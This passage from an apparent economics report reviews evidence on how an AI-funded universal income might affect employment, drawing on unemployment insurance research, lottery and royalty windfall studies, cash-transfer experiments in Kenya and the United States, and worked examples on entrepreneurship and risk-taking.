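|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Permanent, with the amount changing each year | $3,960 a year per household | Nearly all residents | Returns on invested oil revenue |
| Eastern Band of Cherokee | Permanent | $4,000 a year per adult | All tribe members, but few of the area's residents | Profits of the tribe's casino |
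| Kenya | Three installments over eight months | $1,000 per household in total | A third of households in paid villages | Donors outside the area |
| Iran | Open-ended, but fixed in rials | Over a quarter of median household income at first | Nearly the whole country | Higher energy and bread prices |

Alaska's dividend is the best match for AI-funded income in duration and coverage, but it is far too small to live on. The Cherokee payments are closest in their source of funds, because recipients own the business that makes the profits. Iran's payments were large and national, but recipients paid for much of the program themselves. Kenya's payments were too brief to show how people respond to an income for life.

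In Alaska and Kenya, the money also came largely from outside the local economy. A national AI fund might draw on profits that domestic shareholders would otherwise receive. If residents spend 90 cents of each dollar and shareholders would have spent 30, moving a dollar from shareholders to residents adds only 60 cents of demand. A country whose AI companies earned most of their profits abroad would be more like Alaska, because its residents would be spending money that foreigners had paid.

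A region can also import what it doesn't make. If Alaskans work less and buy more, ships can bring the extra goods from Seattle with little effect on American prices. If a whole country with few idle workers produces less and spends more, prices and wages are likely to rise. The central bank may then raise interest rates, which reduces demand and hiring. Neither Alaska's dividend nor the Kenyan experiment was large enough to make a central bank respond.

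A national program would keep more of the spending within its borders than Alaska's does, because money that Alaskans spend on goods from Seattle leaves the state but stays in the United States and supports jobs there. Jones and Marinescu cite an estimate that each dollar of deficit-financed government spending would raise national output by at least $1.70 if the central bank did not respond. A fund that only moved profits from shareholders to everyone else would add less demand than deficit-financed spending. The effect on jobs would be strongest in a recession, when many people are looking for work.

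A dividend of $12,000 per household is about three times Alaska's. If the effects Jones and Marinescu calculated grew in proportion, the income effect would lower employment by about 5 percentage points and extra local demand would raise it by about 3, for a net fall of about 2. Without the extra demand, employment would fall by about 5 points.

AI could help a country meet the extra demand without higher prices, because machines could supply goods that people no longer made. But companies using these machines would need fewer new workers, so the extra spending would do less to offset the fall in employment from people leaving their jobs.

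## How unemployment benefits change job search and job quality

Extra money can change how hard unemployed people look for work and which job offers they accept. Someone with a few months' rent in the bank can turn down a bad job and wait for a better one, or put off looking. Unemployment insurance offers the most evidence on this because governments have often changed how much it pays and for how long.

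Unemployment benefits give people cash to live on, but the payments stop when the recipient starts work. An AI-funded income would provide cash without this penalty for taking a job, so it matters how much of people's response to benefits comes from the cash and how much comes from the penalty.

### Cash in hand and the penalty for taking a job

Chetty (2008), in *Moral Hazard vs. Liquidity and Optimal Unemployment Insurance*, calls the effect of the cash the liquidity effect and the effect of the penalty moral hazard. In the model, an unemployed person chooses s, the chance of finding a job in the current period. A higher s takes more effort, and the person searches harder until further effort would cost more than it gains. The response to a higher benefit then splits into two parts:

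∂s/∂b = ∂s/∂A − ∂s/∂w

b is the benefit, A is the person's cash and w is the wage, and each term is the change in s from one more dollar. The liquidity effect, ∂s/∂A, is negative for people who are short of money, because extra cash makes it easier to stay unemployed. The last term is positive, because a higher wage makes a job worth more. It is subtracted because a benefit that ends on the first day of work acts like a wage cut.

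Suppose an extra dollar is worth 2.5 times as much to a person when unemployed as when employed. The person receives a dollar of benefit only while unemployed, so it reduces the advantage of having a job by 2.5 units. A dollar of unconditional cash is worth 2.5 units without a job and 1 unit with one, so it reduces that advantage by only 1.5. The liquidity effect is then 1.5/2.5, or 60%, of the response to the benefit. For someone with enough savings to spend the same amount in or out of work, the dollar is worth the same either way, and the whole response is moral hazard.

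If liquidity matters, people without savings should respond most to higher benefits. Chetty compared American men who lost their jobs in states and years with high or low benefits. Among the quarter of men with the least liquid wealth, 68% were still out of work after 15 weeks where benefits were high, compared with 55% where they were low. In the next quarter, the figures were 70% and 63%. In the wealthier half, the level of benefits made almost no difference.

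Poorer people might also respond more strongly to the penalty, so Chetty turned to severance pay, which workers keep even if they find a new job the next day. Two surveys covered 2,441 men who had lost their jobs, 471 of whom had received severance. After ten weeks, 75% of those with severance were still out of work, compared with 68% of the others, adjusting for time in their old job. Severance reduced the job-finding rate at the start of unemployment by nearly half among men likely to have few assets, but had little or no effect among wealthier men.

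Chetty then combined the two sets of results. Doubling the benefit would lower the job-finding rate by about 41%, while severance pay lowered it by about 21%. The average severance payment equaled 21.4 weeks of benefits, and the benefits themselves lasted up to 26 weeks, so the severance effect has to be scaled up before the two are comparable:

Liquidity share ≈ (21% × 26 / 21.4) / 41% ≈ 0.6

By this estimate, having cash accounts for about 60% of the extra time people spend out of work when benefits rise. The estimate is weaker because employers don't hand out severance at random. Companies that offer it may employ people with specialized skills, who need longer to find a suitable job with or without severance.

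Austrian law allows a cleaner comparison because workers who lost a job after at least three years with the same employer received two months' pay, while those who fell just short of three years received nothing. David Card, Chetty and Andrea Weber (2007) compared workers on either side of the cutoff, using records on more than half a million job losers, and found that the payment lowered the job-finding rate by 8% to 12%. A similar cutoff gave some workers 30 weeks of unemployment benefits instead of 20, which lowered the rate by 5% to 9% during the first 20 weeks. Two months' pay is tiny compared with lifetime earnings, so people who could borrow easily should hardly have reacted to it.

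Unemployment benefits can lengthen job searches because they give people cash (the liquidity effect) and because people lose them on taking a job (moral hazard). The relative size of these effects differs between countries. *Moral Hazard versus Liquidity and the Optimal Timing of Unemployment Benefits* (Campos, García-Pérez and Reggio, 2022) finds that moral hazard outweighed liquidity in Spain between 1992 and 2012. If Spain is the better guide, an unconditional payment would lengthen job searches much less than a benefit of the same size.

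### How much longer people stay out of work

*Disemployment Effects of Unemployment Insurance* (Cohen and Ganong, 2024) combined 91 estimates from 57 studies. Each estimate is an elasticity, the percentage increase in time out of work when benefits become 1% more generous. The simple average was 0.43 when benefits replaced a larger share of the old wage and 0.46 when they lasted longer.

Both averages are too high, because studies that found a clear effect were about eight times more likely to appear in journals. The most precise third of the estimates had an average elasticity of 0.24, and the least precise third averaged 0.58. Without this bias, the two groups should have had about the same average. For the present-day United States, Cohen and Ganong's corrected elasticities are 0.34 for the size of benefits and 0.23 for their length. If an average claim lasts 16 weeks, a 10% larger benefit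 lengthens it by about four days.

People respond more where benefits are already generous. In Florida, where benefits replace about a third of wages for at most 12 weeks, the predicted elasticity for extra weeks is 0.14. In France, where they replace about two thirds for up to two years, it is 0.80. These predictions come from comparing studies from different places, so other differences between those places could explain part of the gap.

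Economists disagree more about how generous benefits should be. Chetty counts the liquidity effect as a gain because benefits let people search properly when a shortage of cash would have prevented it. On that view, benefits should replace slightly more than half of the old wage. Cohen and Ganong put the figure at 28%. They assume moderate risk aversion, with a standard coefficient of 2, but the 60% liquidity share implies a coefficient of about 5. If people are that risk-averse, benefits are worth considerably more to them than Cohen and Ganong assume.

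### Whether a longer search leads to a better job

A longer job search could be worthwhile if it led to a better job. *Do Unemployment Insurance Benefits Improve Match Quality* (Farooq, Kugler and Muratori, 2020) reports that most European studies find no effect of longer benefits on later earnings. Card, Chetty and Weber also found little or no improvement in the jobs that Austrians took after receiving severance or longer benefits.

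One exception also comes from Austria, where workers aged 40 and over could receive 39 weeks of benefits instead of 30. In *Does Extending Unemployment Benefits Improve Job Quality?*, Nekoei and Weber (2014) compared workers on either side of that age limit. Those with the extra nine weeks stayed out of work about two days longer and found jobs that paid 0.5% more. Someone who earns €30,000 a year would lose about €160 in pay over those two days and then earn €150 more a year, making up the loss in a little over a year if the higher wage lasted.

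The wage gain depends on whom the researchers compare. Zhan (2020), in *Does Extending Unemployment Benefits Improve Job Quality?*, reanalyzed the published version and found that the gain disappears when the comparison includes only people close to the age limit. These people are the most alike apart from their benefits, but limiting the comparison to them also shrinks the sample, which makes a small gain harder to detect.

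In Germany, longer benefits led to lower wages. Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender (2016) also used age limits in the benefit rules in *The Effect of Unemployment Benefits and Nonemployment Durations on Wages*, and they attributed the lower wages to the extra time out of work. Employers may see a long gap as a bad sign, or skills may fade. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that falling wage offers explain about a third of the average pay cut people take after unemployment.

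Nekoei and Weber's explanation fits the results from both countries. People who can collect benefits for longer hold out for higher pay, which raises their next wage, but they also stay unemployed longer while their opportunities shrink, which lowers it. The average effect can be slightly positive, zero or negative, depending on which of these influences is stronger. Nekoei and Weber found larger wage gains among people who were likely to use up their benefits and among those who lost their jobs in a local downturn in their industry.

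American workers may gain a little more. Equitable Growth's *The long-run implications of extending unemployment benefits in the United States* reports that 53 more weeks of benefits around the Great Recession of 2007–2009 improved the match between workers and jobs by 0.9% for White workers, and by more for workers of color. The groups that gained most tended to have less savings, which is consistent with the liquidity effect. But the improvement was small for such a long extension.

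### Job search with money that doesn't stop

Unlike unemployment benefits, the $1,000 a month in OpenResearch's trial continued when recipients found work. The average spell without a job lasted 7.8 months in the control group, and the payments lengthened it by 0.8 months, or about 10%. Vivalt and colleagues consider this small compared with the effects of extending unemployment benefits, and suggest that part of the difference is because recipients kept the money when they found work.

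A rough calculation supports them. Someone who earned $3,000 a month would get about $1,300 a month in unemployment benefits at the average American rate. Adding $950 a month, the gap between OpenResearch's two groups, would raise the benefit by 73%. With an elasticity of 0.34, the person would spend about 25% longer on benefits. Studies that count all time without a job, as OpenResearch did, find elasticities about 0.12 lower, which would mean about 16% longer without a job. The unconditional payment had roughly 40% to 65% of the effect expected from a benefit that stops when the person finds work. Chetty's 60% is in that range, though partly by luck, because the elasticities come mostly from smaller changes in benefits and many people in the trial who had no job weren't looking for one.

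Recipients were more likely than the control group to have applied for a job recently, but they sent about 0.8 fewer applications over three months than the control group's average of 5.5. They may have been choosier, since more of them said they would only take a job that was meaningful or had flexible hours. However, they applied for much the same kinds of jobs, and the differences in applications and job requirements are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

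Recipients did not get better jobs. Vivalt and colleagues combined 35 measures of job quality, including pay, benefits, training, stability and daily working conditions, and could rule out an improvement of more than 0.022 standard deviations, which is close to zero. Recipients' hourly wages were 13 cents lower, and the researchers could rule out a gain of more than 58 cents. The trial could not have detected a gain as small as the Austrian 0.5%, which would be only 10 cents on a $20 wage. These comparisons cover only people with jobs, and recipients were slightly less likely to have one, but that difference is too small to hide a large improvement.

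The payments raised the share of people who moved to a different labor market during the trial by 1.8 percentage points, from about 12% in the control group. On average, job prospects were not clearly better in the new places, so people may have moved for family, cheaper housing or other reasons.

### When there are too few jobs

All these comparisons leave out what happens to other job seekers. If one person searches less, someone else may get the job. Suppose 100 people are looking for work and employers will fill exactly 20 openings. Each person's chance of getting one depends on how hard they search compared with everyone else.

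| Who searches half as hard | Chance of a job for those who slow down | Chance for the others | Total hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 20% | 20 |
| One person | 10% | 20% | 20 |
| Half of the job seekers | 13% | 27% | 20 |
| Everyone | 20% | – | 20 |

Economists call a benefit's effect on one person the micro effect and the effect of giving everyone the benefit the macro effect. If half of job seekers receive a benefit and search less, a study may find that they are half as likely to find a job as those without it. But if employers still hire as many people as before, the micro effect is large and the macro effect is zero.

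Camille Landais, Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez (2018) argue that recessions resemble this example. Wages don't fall far enough for employers to want everyone who is looking, so there is a shortage of jobs however hard people search. Economists call this job rationing. In a boom, employers struggle to fill their openings, so slower search leaves positions empty longer and reduces total hiring. Benefits should therefore do less harm to employment in a recession than in a boom.

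Starting in 1988, Austria extended unemployment benefits in some regions to 209 weeks for workers aged 50 and over, up from as little as 30. Lalive, Landais and Zweimüller (2015) compared workers in those regions who did not qualify with similar workers in other regions. The ineligible workers in the regions with extended benefits found jobs faster and were less likely to be out of work for a long time, as the rationing argument predicts. Four years of benefits is extreme, though, and some older workers could stay on benefits until they retired. A smaller program would leave fewer openings for others.

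### The case that benefits destroy jobs

Generous benefits could instead reduce the number of job openings. If unemployed people can afford to refuse low pay, employers have to offer higher wages, so they earn less from each new worker and advertise fewer jobs. The macro effect would then be larger than the micro effect. Marcus Hagedorn, Fatih Karahan and colleagues (2016) found evidence for this in the Great Recession, when the United States extended benefits from the usual 26 weeks to up to 99. They compared neighboring counties across state borders where the limits differed, and concluded that the extensions caused most of the lasting rise in unemployment, mainly by discouraging employers from creating jobs.

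Christopher Boone, Arindrajit Dube and colleagues (2021) also compared counties across state borders and found no significant effect on employment. Their most precise estimates rule out a fall of more than about a third of a percentage point in the share of people with jobs. In *How Much Did Extended Unemployment Insurance Increase Unemployment?*, Furth points out a built-in problem with this method. If many people commute across the border, the two counties share a labor market, but if few do, there is less reason to expect the counties to be alike.

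Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, John Coglianese and Loukas Karabarbounis (2018) used errors in unemployment data instead of borders. States qualified for longer benefits when their measured unemployment rate was high enough, and the government later revised many of those measurements. The revisions showed that some states had extended benefits because of an error. From these accidental extensions, they estimated that the longer benefits of the Great Recession raised the unemployment rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. This is the most convincing of the three designs, because the errors had little to do with actual economic conditions.

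Evidence from Austria also weakens the wage part of the vacancy argument. Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues (2021), in *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, studied four large changes in benefit levels there and found that the wages of people with jobs hardly responded. Under a standard bargaining model, wages would rise by 24 to 48 cents for each dollar increase in the value of being out of work. Employers might still advertise fewer jobs if openings took longer to fill, but they don't seem to face the higher wages that the argument relies on.

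Cohen and Ganong found five studies that compared whole labor markets with different benefits. On average, benefits affected time out of work about as much in these studies (the macro effect) as in studies of individuals (the micro effect). Cohen and Ganong's results rule out a macro effect of zero in the United States, and also one much larger than the micro effect. The five studies do not show whether the macro effect shrinks in a slump. They also follow only people who are already unemployed, so they would miss any effect on how many people lose or leave their jobs.

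### The pandemic supplements

In 2020, the United States added $600 a week to unemployment benefits until the end of July. Many people received more than they had earned at work. A later supplement paid $300 a week, and the last of these payments ended in September 2021. Peter Ganong, Fiona Greig and colleagues (2024) found that the supplements had a large effect on spending but only a small one on how quickly people found jobs.

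The extra spending makes the effect on employment harder to interpret. Hornstein, Karabarbounis and colleagues (2023) note in *Disincentive Effects of Unemployment Insurance Benefits* that benefits discourage work but also support demand, which may be why studies often find little overall effect on employment. To remove the effect of demand, they compared small restaurants and shops in the same neighborhoods, since these businesses share most of the extra customers.

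In June 2021, 22 states ended the extra benefits early. Kyle Coombs, Arindrajit Dube and colleagues (2021) used bank records to follow people who had been on benefits in late April. By early August, the share still on benefits was 35 percentage points lower in the 22 states than elsewhere, but the share with a job was only 4.4 points higher. So about one in eight of those who lost benefits had found work because of the change. Job rationing can't easily explain such a weak response, because American employers were advertising a record number of jobs that summer. Worries about the virus, childcare or a return to the old job may have mattered more than the benefits.

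An unconditional payment to everyone would be closest to the last row of the table, because any slowdown in search would extend to all job seekers rather than one group. If jobs were scarce, people could search less without much effect on total hiring. If employers were short of workers, slower search would leave more positions empty, and the evidence from Austria, Germany and OpenResearch gives little reason to expect better jobs to make up for it.

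## Whether cash helps people start businesses

People who have enough money to wait for a better job might also use it to start a business. Cash can pay for equipment, stock and rent before the business has customers, and cover the owner's living costs until it makes a profit. If an AI-funded income led many people to start businesses, their work would make up for some of the work lost when others cut their hours, and the new businesses might hire.

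### Too little capital, or a wish to be one's own boss

The economists David Evans and Boyan Jovanovic argued in 1989 that some capable people don't start businesses because they can't raise enough money. In their model, banks lend only in proportion to what a person already owns:

k ≤ λA

Here k is the capital a person can put into a business, A is their wealth, and λ is at least one. If λ is 2, the person can borrow as much as they already have.

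For example, a baker might have a job that pays $35,000 a year. After all costs, including interest, she could make $25,000 a year baking at home with $10,000 of equipment, $38,000 from a market stall that costs $20,000 to set up, or $45,000 from a shop that costs $40,000 to set up. If λ is 2, her choice depends on her savings.

| Savings | Most she can invest | Best business income | What she does |
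|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $10,000 | $25,000 | Stays in her job |
| $10,000 | $20,000 | $38,000 | Opens a stall |
| $20,000 | $40,000 | $45,000 | Opens the shop |
| $100,000 | $200,000 | $45,000 | Opens the shop |

An employee with a profitable idea for a shop can't open it if she has only $5,000 in savings, and with $10,000 she starts too small. A gift of $15,000 would let her leave her job and open the shop, but it would change nothing if she already had $100,000.

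Richer people may also start businesses because they enjoy working for themselves and can afford to earn less. Suppose the shop would bring in only $30,000. The baker might want to be her own boss, but not enough to give up $5,000 a year. With an extra $12,000 a year from another source, she might do it. Erik Hurst and Benjamin Pugsley have argued that many small business owners want this kind of independence and have little interest in growth.

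If people don't start businesses because they lack capital, cash should lead to new businesses, mostly among people with good prospects and few savings, and those businesses should survive after the money stops. Another possibility is that people use the cash to work for themselves despite lower earnings. In that case, it should keep weak businesses open even if the owner was never short of cash, and many should close when the money runs out.

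### Lottery winners who open businesses

In *Liquidity Constraints, Cash Windfalls, and Entrepreneurship*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) used Taiwanese tax records of lottery winnings and business ownership to compare winners of large prizes with winners of small ones, and current winners with future ones. Winning more than 1.5 million Taiwan dollars (about US$50,000) raised the number of businesses people owned by 12.3%, or one extra business for every 40 such winners. The effect lasted at least five years.

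Big winners who had never owned a business became 1.5 percentage points more likely to start one. The increase came from people with high earnings but no liquid savings, the people Evans and Jovanovic had in mind. Most of the new businesses were incorporated, which makes a business legally separate from its owner. Economists often treat incorporation as a sign that the owner hopes to expand the business.

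People who already owned businesses added new incorporated ones, but they were no more likely to keep their old ones going. If they had mainly wanted to go on being their own boss, the money should have helped the old businesses last longer. An earlier version of the study, by Huang, Han and colleagues (2023), used a simpler comparison and found that the effect of a prize stopped growing at about 30 million Taiwan dollars, close to the average capital of an incorporated company there. The effect also stops growing in the last row of the baker's table.

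In Canada, the effect of a lottery prize on business ownership depends on the winner's age. *The Opposing Effects of Wealth on Younger and Older Entrepreneurs* (d'Astous, Mikhed and colleagues, 2025) linked lottery winners in one province to tax records on the companies they owned. For each extra 100,000 Canadian dollars won, winners aged 21 to 54 became 1.5 percentage points more likely to own an incorporated business, while those aged 55 to 64 became 2.3 percentage points less likely. About 13% of all winners had owned one before winning.

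The younger winners' incorporated businesses had about the same sales, profits and chances of having employees as before, though profits rose at unincorporated businesses. Many older winners retired, and the companies they kept had lower sales and were less likely to employ anyone. When d'Astous and colleagues combined the two age groups, they found no effect on how businesses performed, so a study that reported only the average would have missed both responses.

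They conclude that the gains in business size among younger owners do not make up for the decline among older ones. But the younger group spans 34 years of age and the older one only 10, so if every age had the same number of people and everyone received $100,000, the share of people who own an incorporated business would still rise by about 0.6 percentage points. A yearly payment for life would favor the young even more, because they would collect it for longer.

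American lottery winners do not seem to earn enough from new businesses to replace their lost wages. Golosov and colleagues found that household earnings fell even when self-employment income was included. Their measure covers income from sole proprietorships, farms and partnerships, but it would miss profits that an owner left inside a company.

### Royalties that run out

Between 2005 and 2015, gas companies drilled thousands of wells in the Barnett Shale in Texas and paid royalties to the owners of the gas rights. Many owners had inherited the rights from ancestors who settled the area, and they lived all over the United States. In *Personal Wealth and Self-Employment*, Bellon, Cookson and colleagues (2020) matched the payments to credit bureau records, which list people's jobs. They compared people who received more than $50,000 in total with similar people who received less or nothing.

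Large payments raised the self-employment rate by about 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 1.8%. The true average is higher because the credit bureau misses some part-time self-employment. People who were already self-employed became 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to stay self-employed, but the payments did not lead people with regular jobs to become self-employed.

Some wells ran dry, which shows whether the businesses could survive without the royalties. Among people whose large payments had ended, the whole increase in self-employment had disappeared, and they were slightly less likely to be self-employed than people who had received little or nothing. If the money had paid for profitable projects, those businesses should have been able to survive without it by then. The effect was also no stronger among people with low credit scores or heavy debts, who should have had the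 most trouble raising capital. Bellon and colleagues concluded that people had mostly used the royalties to keep being their own boss.

The published version of the study gives more support to Evans and Jovanovic. In *Personal Wealth, Self-Employment, and Business Ownership*, Bellon, Cookson and colleagues (2021) separated business ownership from self-employment. Large windfalls raised the rate at which people formed businesses by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points, but did not make those businesses last longer. People also stayed self-employed for longer after a large windfall, though they were no more likely to become self-employed. Bellon and colleagues suggest that a shortage of money affects people differently depending on why they want to work for themselves.

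Both explanations therefore seem right about different people. Someone who wants to open a company may need capital once, while a freelance designer with few clients may need a few hundred dollars every month. Royalties arrive over time, so they resemble an AI-funded income more closely than a lottery prize does. If the payments had never ended, many of the businesses that closed when the wells ran dry would presumably have stayed open. Their owners would have been happier, but the rest of the economy might have gained little.

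### When a whole province wins

Spain's Christmas lottery gives thousands of people in one place a large sum on the same day. About three quarters of the population takes part. A single outlet usually sells all the tickets with a given number, and friends, relatives and colleagues often split a ticket. On average, the winning province receives prizes worth almost 6% of its yearly economic output.

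*How Do Cash Windfalls Affect Entrepreneurship?* (Bermejo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2024) compares provinces that won the lottery with others, adjusting for how much each spent on tickets. An extra €3,760 of disposable income per person leads to an estimated 271 more new firms in a province each year, an increase of about 13%. New firms also create about 1,000 more jobs, an increase of 16%. Firms founded in winning provinces were larger and more profitable than other new firms for at least four years, and they survived longer. This suggests that the founders weren't mainly using the money to become their own bosses.

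Bermejo and colleagues compared industries, as Jones and Marinescu did in Alaska, to see whether some people also opened businesses because they expected more local customers. The effect was about the same in industries that sell mainly to local people and in those that don't, and it was strongest in industries that depend on outside finance and in provinces where credit was hard to get. Bermejo and colleagues think local demand did not rise much, because Spanish provinces buy most of their goods from elsewhere.

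Existing firms did not grow or become more profitable, but they paid higher wages, probably because the new firms were competing for the same workers. A tight labor market also makes leaving a job less risky, since a founder who fails can quickly find another job. Bermejo and colleagues think this is why self-employment rose in Spain but people did not move into it after the Texas royalties, which were too scattered to affect any one labor market.

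The Spanish lottery windfall averaged €3,760 per person, but most residents won nothing, and the winners got enough to start a business. The first prize pays €20,000 for each euro played, so even a €2 share of a ticket brings in €40,000. A universal dividend with the same total would give everyone that average, which is too little to open many kinds of business.

### Unemployment benefits as start-up capital

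Since 1985, unemployed people in Portugal have been able to collect their remaining benefits as a lump sum if they use the money to start a business. If they do other paid work within three years, they must repay the full amount. They can instead suspend their benefits while they run the business and resume them if it fails. Which option people choose helps show whether they need money to invest or protection in case the business fails.

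Ferreira, Lopes and colleagues (2022), in *Public Funding and Non-Frontier Entrepreneurship*, studied 1.3 million people who claimed benefits between 2005 and 2012. During that period, people who lost their jobs just after turning 30, 40 or 45 could claim for longer than slightly younger people, so they could also collect an average of just over €3,000 more to start a business. The extra money could matter a good deal, since the average unemployed worker had less than €7,000 in financial wealth and a new incorporated business started with about €20,000 of its owners' money.

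A 10% increase in the money available raised the number of people who used the program to start incorporated businesses by about 6.5%. The effect on unincorporated businesses was less than a third as large. People who suspended their benefits had the safety net but no capital, and among them longer benefits increased only unincorporated businesses. Similarly, a French reform that protected founders' benefits mainly encouraged small sole businesses. Capital seems to matter most for people who want to build a company, while a safety net seems to matter most for people who want to work for themselves.

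The response was larger in the financial crises of 2008 and 2011, when banks were lending less, and 2.5 times as large for women as for men. But people whose earlier wages were in the bottom third did not respond. They may have had fewer ideas that could pay off, or too little money of their own to add. Taiwan's results also came from people with high earnings, so a payment aimed at the poor might lead to fewer companies than these studies suggest.

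More money also produced stronger businesses. Ferreira and colleagues estimated the effect on people who would have started a business anyway, so that changes in who became a founder would not distort the result. Each extra euro of benefits added about one euro of the owner's money and almost four euros of debt to the business, so the cash helped founders to borrow. Each €10,000 paid out created 1.5 years of employment by the time a business was one year old and 5.3 years by the time it was eight.

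These results come from a program that requires recipients to invest the money, and the threat of repayment discourages people who have little faith in their plans. Only 1.4% of people on benefits used the program, and they had earned about 60% more than other workers before losing their jobs. An AI-funded income would also reach the other 98.6%, most of whom would spend it on something else. It would therefore cost much more per job created, though creating jobs would not be its main purpose.

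### A lump sum, two years or twelve in Kenya

The best evidence on how the timing of payments matters comes from an experiment in 295 villages in rural Kenya, run with GiveDirectly and separate from the one that measured the transfer multiplier. *Universal Basic Income: Short-Term Results from a Long-Term Experiment in Kenya*, by Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), reports results as of the end of 2019, almost two years after the payments began. Within each village chosen for payments, every adult received money in the same way.

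| Payment to each adult | Villages | Received by the time of the survey | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 within two months | 71 | About $500 | Nothing |
| $0.75 a day, paid monthly for 2 years | 80 | About $500 | The last few payments |
| $0.75 a day, paid monthly for 12 years | 44 | About $500 | Ten more years |
| None | 100 | – | – |

The three groups had received about the same amount so far, so they differed only in how the money had arrived and what people expected next. The sums were large by local standards. In the baseline survey, 85% of households reported going hungry at least once in the past year, and only 21% had a business other than a farm.

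Villages with the 12-year income had 14% more businesses than villages without payments, and their businesses' combined profit, not counting the family's own labor as a cost, was 52% higher. Most of the growth was in small shops. People did not work less overall, but they spent fewer hours working for wages on other people's farms and slightly more in their own businesses. Wages rose for those who still worked as employees. American lottery winners, by contrast, worked less after winning, but these households were much poorer and had fewer regular jobs to leave.

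The lump sum had larger effects on the number of businesses and their earnings than the 12-year income did, though the differences were not statistically significant. It did this even though someone who collects $0.75 a day for 12 years gets almost $3,300, more than six times the lump sum. In OPB's *It's one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023), Andrew Zeitlin, an economist who did not work on the study, called the lump sum's performance impressive.

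Monthly payments for two years had a clearly smaller effect on the number of businesses than the lump sum, and the effect was too small to be statistically significant. Because the two payments had the same value, neither the villagers' wealth nor their extra spending power can explain the difference. Banerjee and colleagues explain it with a model in which some people could start a profitable business, but only by first paying a large fixed cost. They can't borrow, and their savings lose value because they have nowhere safe to keep them.

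In one simulation, a household has about $1,430 in savings and the business costs $2,900, both adjusted for Kenya's lower prices. The monthly payments come to about $130 per household, so even if the household saved every dollar, it would need about 11 months to afford the business. A household with the lump sum opens the business right away. One with the long income spends less for a while to save up and opens it later, because it will then have years of extra income to invest in the business. A household with the short income, which lasts only 12 months in the simulation, never opens it, because the payments would end at about the time it had saved enough. If the business costs $1,450 instead, all three households open it immediately.

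People's savings habits fit this explanation. Kenyans often join savings clubs in which members pay in regularly and take turns collecting the pot. If 12 people each put in $10 a month, every member gets $120 once a year. In a later survey, people with the 12-year income were paying more into these clubs than people in villages without payments, and the difference equaled about a fifth of their transfers. The increase was significantly smaller in the other two groups. People with the 12-year income did not borrow more, even though they could expect ten more years of payments.

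The long income had other advantages that the model leaves out. Shopkeepers in those villages knew that their neighbors would have money to spend for years. The payments also continued if a business failed. Depression fell about half as much in the lump-sum villages as in the 12-year-income villages, and Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people who had invested everything worried about having nothing to fall back on.

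*Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020) found that recipients lost the extra income from their new businesses during the pandemic, which coincided with the lean season before harvest. The first survey came at a good time for shopkeepers, so it is too early to say that the lump sum was the better choice.

### A thousand dollars a month in Texas and Illinois

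OpenResearch's American recipients became more interested in starting businesses, but few did. Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients were significantly more willing to take financial risks, as measured by survey questions and a series of choices involving real money. Recipients were also significantly more likely to have an idea for a business and think they would start one within five years. They were only very slightly more likely to have started a business or be close to someone who had, and this increase was not significant.

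The confidence interval includes an increase of up to 2.5 percentage points, or 25 extra businesses among 1,000 recipients. The 1.5-point increases in Taiwan and Canada are well within that range, so the trial doesn't contradict the lottery studies. It was too small to detect effects of that size. The estimate also grew each year and came close to statistical significance in the third, as one would expect if people needed time to save or work out a plan.

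Even the top of that range would not change the overall effect on work, because the businesses were tiny. One recipient printed T-shirts, and another bought a vending machine for an apartment block. Such businesses may matter a lot to their owners, but they would not replace much of the $1,800 a year in income that the average recipient gave up.

In Texas and Illinois, as in Kenya, recipients of monthly payments who needed a large sum to start a business had to save up for it. The payments lasted three years, compared with two in Kenya, but the baker with $5,000 in savings would still have to put away the whole $1,000 a month for 15 months to open her shop. By then the payments would be nearly half over. Recipients' net worth barely changed during the trial, so few can have saved that much. A lump sum of $36,000 would let her open at once, but Community Jameel's *How universal basic income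 would work best* warns that a lump sum isn't replaced once it's gone.

A lasting income would give people time to save up for a business and support them through the slow months after it opened. It could also work more like a lump sum if people could collect some of it early, as in Portugal. Someone entitled to $1,000 a month for life might take $36,000 now and accept $500 a month for the next six years, ignoring interest. They would have the capital to start a business and still have some income if it failed.

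## Whether protection against failure makes people take more risks

A founder who will still have an income if the business fails has less to lose by starting it. The same is true of other career risks, such as joining a young company or moving to a new city without a job lined up. Besides providing this insurance, money can make people more willing to take risks by making them richer, because a given loss then matters less to them.

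### A good gamble that people turn down

Suppose a worker earns $40,000 a year in a safe job and has an idea for a business. The business would be equally likely to leave her with $10,000 or $120,000. The average is $65,000, far more than her salary, but she would struggle to live on $10,000.

Economists often describe such a person with logarithmic utility, which means that a given percentage change in income matters equally to her at any level of income. Going from $10,000 to $20,000 is as good as going from $60,000 to $120,000. With equal odds, the business is then worth the same to her as a certain income of:

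C = √(income if it fails × income if it succeeds)

Without a payment, C is √($10,000 × $120,000), or about $34,600, so she stays in her job. The table shows how a $12,000 payment changes this.

| Payment | Safe job | Business fails | Business succeeds | What the business is worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | $10,000 | $120,000 | $34,600 |
| $12,000 in every case | $52,000 | $22,000 | $132,000 | $53,900 |
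| $12,000 only if the business fails | $40,000 | $22,000 | $120,000 | $51,400 |

She starts the business with either payment. The unconditional $12,000 also makes her better off in the safe job, so the business beats the job by only $1,900. If she gets the money only when the business fails, the difference is $11,400. Paying only for failures costs an average of $6,000 per founder instead of $12,000, and nothing for the many people who keep their jobs. A failure payment of just over $3,300 would be enough to get her to start the business, while an unconditional payment would have to exceed $8,000.

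The example assumes that she can't save, borrow or buy private insurance, that she cares only about this year's income, and that she knows the odds and can't change them. The result also depends on the logarithmic form, because some people may be no more willing to risk a given sum when they are richer. An unconditional payment would not change their decision, but a failure payment still could.

In practice, founders can affect their odds, which creates moral hazard. Suppose a founder could work less hard, lowering her chance of success from 50% to 40%. Without a payment, that drop would be as bad for her as losing 22% of her income. Either payment would reduce the equivalent loss to about 16%, weakening her incentive to work hard. A failure payment also gives her a reason to hide her earnings or close a business that is merely struggling. If her chance of success fell below about 27%, the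 business would earn less on average than the safe job, and the economy would lose from her leaving that job.

A very generous failure payment would also attract people with poor ideas. If the payment were $25,000, she would be better off leaving her job for a business with a one-in-eight chance of success, even though such a business earns less than $24,000 on average.

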